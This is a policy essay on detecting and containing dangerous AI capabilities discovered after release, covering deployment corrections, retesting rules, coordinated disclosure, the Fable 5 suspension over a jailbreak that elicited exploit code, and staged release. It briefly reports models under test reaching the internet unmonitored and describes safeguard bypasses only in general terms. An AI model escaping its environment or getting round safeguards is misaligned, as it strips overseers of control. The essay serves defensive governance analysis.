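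In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that popular forecasts overstate how fast AI is advancing. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI, he finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. Between June and October 2026, the 80 per cent horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check.

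This is a serious objection to using benchmark horizons to forecast ordinary work, but it is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities. Records of everyday use show what staff chose to give an agent and what it did reliably, whereas an attacker may need only one success. Some attacks also resemble the tidy benchmark tasks, because the attacker can quickly see whether each step has worked. Naam's evidence is more relevant to harms that involve long, messy projects with unclear feedback.

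Kapoor and colleagues also think that benchmarks can err in either direction. They note that agents' horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight are 10 to 100 times shorter than their horizons for text tasks. If horizons double every four months, visual tasks lag text tasks by 13 to 27 months. A forecaster who used the text horizon to forecast a danger that requires visual work would predict it one to two years too early.

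An index of general ability can also stay on trend while ability in one dangerous field grows faster. AISI said the April 2026 models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. Results on a single task can differ from the average for its field too. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test. The average trend is therefore a better guide to how many dangerous tasks models will be able to do than to when they will manage a particular one.

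### Forecasts that survive late discovery

Discovering a capability after a model's release can only show that the capability arrived earlier than previously thought. Such a discovery can prove wrong a forecast that no model will be able to do something before 2028, but it only makes a forecast that some model will be able to do it by 2028 more likely to be true. Safety decisions usually depend on forecasts that a capability won't arrive before a certain date, since a developer who delays building a safeguard is assuming that the danger won't arrive before the safeguard is ready.

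Late discoveries also don't invalidate a forecast of a test result under fixed conditions. For example, AISI reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that they are similar to those in the test. A better harness would not make that statement false. But it measures danger only if real attackers face similar limits, and they don't, because a run with twenty times the tokens costs about $10.

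The trend still holds if testers measure old and new models at the same budgets and find the same slope at each. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models in this way over a wide range of budgets. Results at the top of the range are a guide to what a state or a large company could do, and results at the bottom are a guide to misuse by people with little money. METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring ability that a plain score is adequate for tasks where extra spending hardly changes it, but the measure has to take spending into account for tasks where spending raises the score a lot.

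Anyone who publishes a date for a dangerous capability should therefore state:

- the task, and the success rate that counts as dangerous
- the token budget, the number of attempts and the cost
- the harness and tools, and any feedback the model gets on its answers
- how much a person may help, and how the testers treat cheating
- whether the forecast covers released models only
- how far the date would move if elicitation improved

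The last item takes one line of arithmetic. Using the figures above, a forecaster might write: "Within about six months, the best model will succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 32 hours, given 50 million tokens per task, a simple harness and no human help. If someone builds a harness that doubles the model's horizon, it will reach that level within about one month."

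## Whether a danger found after release can still be contained

A forecast that misses a danger does less damage if people can respond once the danger appears. Someone has to detect the new ability, report it, judge how serious it is, and then restrict the model or withdraw it. This works only if

time to detect + time to report + time to assess + time to act < time until serious misuse

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a harness that makes a model much better at fraud, and criminals need three weeks to put it to use. A developer that notices the harness within two days, takes a week to assess it and can change its service overnight can respond before the criminals are ready, but one that first hears of it after a month is too late. If the criminals built the harness themselves, nobody else may know about it until people have been defrauded.

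Developers can be slow to detect a danger even inside their own systems. OpenAI took weeks to notice that models it was testing had reached the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

### Corrections after release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out what a developer can do when it finds a dangerous ability, behaviour or use in a model that people already have. They sort the options into five kinds:

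| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restricting users | Block particular users, or keep access only for approved ones |
| Limiting frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications |
| Restricting capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, or stop users fine-tuning it |
| Restricting uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools |
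| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, switch off its computers or delete it |

Developers can combine output filters, which suit dangers that lie in recognisable text, with frequency limits, which suit dangers that depend on scale. O'Brien and colleagues also list training a model to remove a dangerous capability as an option, but they note that one common method only steers the model away from dangerous outputs. The capability may remain, and someone with better elicitation methods could bring it out.

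The framework borrows four stages from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the work is in preparation, when the developer decides what will trigger a correction and who can order one, writes the possibility of a correction into customers' contracts, and arranges substitutes for customers who cannot safely lose the service.

One of the paper's two invented cases is about a late discovery:

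1. Company A raises the number of prompts that users can send each hour. Harnesses that used to stall after a few minutes now run without interruption, and start-ups sell them widely.
2. Journalists discover that a political group has used agents built on the model to destabilise a small country. Other agents have been stealing trade secrets about computer chips.
3. The company's security team sees the news and calls an emergency meeting. It already has a plan for users who stretch the model's abilities.
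4. It brings back the hourly limit for everyone except approved customers whose work affects safety, such as emergency services. It also tells customers, government agencies and other developers.
5. The company identifies the culprits and adds further restrictions. Several months later, it lifts the limit.

The response is sensible, but the company learns of the danger from a newspaper, after the harm has begun. Lowering the hourly limit also works only if the misuse requires many prompts. A tenfold cut stretches a five-day operation to 50 days, which may be enough to ruin it, but hardly affects someone who needs only 20 good answers. The culprits might also open more accounts, so the company has to know who its users are.

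A model becomes harder to shut down the longer people have relied on it. O'Brien and colleagues mention two early models that their developers withdrew before many applications depended on them, Microsoft's Tay after 16 hours and Meta's Galactica after three days. If a developer discovers a danger after a year, hospitals or power companies may already have built the model into their work. The developer would then have to weigh a possible harm against the certain disruption of a shutdown and the risk of losing customers to competitors.

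### When developers have to look again

A developer is more likely to detect a new ability if it is required to retest old models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Each report describes the models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. If someone builds a powerful new harness the day after that date, Anthropic might not have to publish an assessment of it for about seven months.

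The policy requires an extra analysis between reports when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new harness or tool for an existing model does not trigger this requirement, and neither does an outsider's discovery, though Anthropic can still choose to act sooner.

Shorter intervals can lead to rushed tests. Anthropic's first policy called for retesting every three months. Anthropic (2026) explains that it missed this deadline by three days in 2024 because its staff were improving their elicitation, and that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting. A hurried retest that leaves out the newest methods would miss what it was meant to find, so retesting when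 new methods appear seems more useful than shortening the interval.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 comes closer to this. It applies again when a significant change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, makes the earlier assessment out of date. A new tool can count, but the framework's examples are all changes made by OpenAI, not harnesses built by others. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Those triggers also depend on the developer's own work.

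The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has the broadest triggers. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks must update their report to the EU's AI Office if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include access to more tools, more computing power when the model runs, and changes in how people build the model into other systems. For their most capable models, signatories must generally update the report at least every six months. XBOW's results with GPT-5 could require an update if the developer considered them material.

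### Who has to be told

Most reporting rules cover incidents rather than abilities. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Such incidents mostly involve harm that has already happened, so a developer that learned of a dangerous ability before anyone had misused it would often have nothing to report. In Europe, the AI Office could learn of the same discovery through an updated model report.

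*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a way to fill this gap. It borrows from software security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the supplier privately and allow time for a repair. Developers and outside researchers would report a newly found capability to a single government coordinator, which would assess the report and pass it to the agencies that could prepare a defence. Someone who found that a model could locate houses from photographs might report it to the coordinator, so that shelters and the police heard before the public did.

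This could shorten the time needed for reporting and assessment, because the person who discovers an ability seldom knows who is exposed to it. It would also create a list of dangerous abilities that spies and criminals would want. Honest researchers would have to delay publication, and those who doubted that the government would act might refuse to. Some researchers already give warnings voluntarily, as Kapoor and colleagues did when they told Apple about their app-publishing agent.

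OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to notifying the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. Anthropic has also opened a scheme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. The scheme does not cover a better harness that needs no jailbreak, although such a harness could make the model just as dangerous.

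### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a widely used model, within hours. Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive security work. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
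| 12 June | The US government orders it to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for all customers.

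The cause was a weakness in the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about this before the Commerce Secretary sent his letter.

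The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a narrow bypass that revealed minor, previously known flaws. The company later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei had refused.

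If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension removed almost no dangerous ability, because anyone could get the same result from another model. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check it. Officials with a credible warning also had to decide before such tests were complete. Eighteen days without a model is a minor loss if the danger is real, but it is much harder to justify if a cheaper model does the same thing.

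Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which would also work for most newly discovered abilities:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and effort an attacker still needs.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can obtain the method.

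By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. A published harness that let an old model break into most company networks would score high on all four. Agreed scores would help a government choose between a new filter, limits on some users and full withdrawal.

In this case, Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. The company says that government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

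### Powers to restrict and withdraw

Export controls are poorly suited to containing a dangerous model. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left every American user with access, including any who wanted to carry out an attack. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law.

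Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself, with access to the model and its source code, if the developer's documents are not enough or if it suspects a large-scale risk. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process gives a developer more chance to respond than a sudden letter would, but a danger that spreads within days could do so before an evaluation is finished.

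Voluntary promises to stop are weaker than they were. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). Under version 3.4, Anthropic's firm commitment to delay applies to a model that could automate AI research, and only while the company has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers could set the pace of development. That may be true of a race to build new models, but it is a less convincing reason to keep selling an existing model after finding a danger that rival models lack.

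### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives a model to a few people first, while an unexpected danger is still easy to contain. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. It kept these two levels of access for its next models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was generally available in September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

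OpenAI has also begun restricting access to new models. It first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the US government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In September it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users, but gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

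How much a trial reveals depends on how many people take part and who they are. If one ordinary user in 100,000 would come across a hazardous ability in a month, a month-long trial with 1,000 such users has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, and one with 100,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A thousand specialists who were each 100 times as likely to find it would also have a 63 per cent chance. Choosing security experts for Mythos Preview therefore made sense for finding cyber abilities, but they were unlikely to notice an unexpected ability in chemistry or in finding people from their holiday photographs.

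Two levels of access also leave the dangerous ability in the public version, behind safeguards. If someone gets past those safeguards, the developer has to rely on the later steps.

### Models that nobody can recall

None of O'Brien and colleagues' corrections works reliably once a developer has published a model's weights, so their framework excludes such models. People can run a downloaded copy on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do, limit their prompts or switch the model off. The developer can stop offering the weights, and a court can order websites to remove them, but neither step deletes the copies people already have. The Commission's power to order a recall has the same practical limit.

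Publishing weights therefore gives up the option of correcting a mistake. If q is the chance that someone later finds a serious hazardous capability, the expected cost of giving up that option is

q × (harm if nobody can withdraw the model − harm if the developer can)

If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent and the harms are $50 billion and $10 billion, the expected cost is 2 per cent of the difference, or $800 million. The benefits of open weights for research, competition and privacy might still be greater, but a developer that counts only the dangers it has already measured will leave this cost out.

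Open-weight models also limit how much restricting a closed model can help. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The lag in a particular field can be longer or shorter, but if the average held for a given danger, keeping a closed model from the public would give defenders about three months before people could download a similar model. Axios reported in June 2026 that Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and were getting closer to a competitor for Mythos.

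An open model can even force a company to withdraw a closed one. In O'Brien and colleagues' other hypothetical case, someone leaks one company's weights, and people use the leaked model to find ways around a second company's filters faster than that company can fix them. The second company has to take its model offline, even though the model itself has not changed.

### Whether wide release helps the defence

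Supporters of wide release reply that it speeds up discovery and defence as well as misuse. Most users are honest, so an honest user will probably find a new ability first. Security teams can also use a widely available model to find flaws to repair, as AISLE did. Restrictions can hinder this work. When the government suspended Mythos 5, the organisations using it for defence lost access to it for at least two weeks.

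A danger found after release is easiest to contain where defenders can fix the flaws they find. A software supplier that learns of a flaw can patch it, though attackers can still exploit the flaw on any machine without the patch. Giving defenders access a few weeks early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gets much of the benefit of wide release while fewer attackers have access. Biological harms have no comparably quick fix, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

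An honest user finding a danger first also helps only if that user tells someone who can act before telling everyone else. The craze for using o3 to work out where photographs were taken began within a day of its release, and anyone who read about it could try the same thing. OpenAI could still have restricted that use because o3 ran on its own computers. If people had been able to download the model, the only defence left would have been for people in hiding to take down their pictures, which would have worked only if they had heard the news and nobody had already saved a copy.
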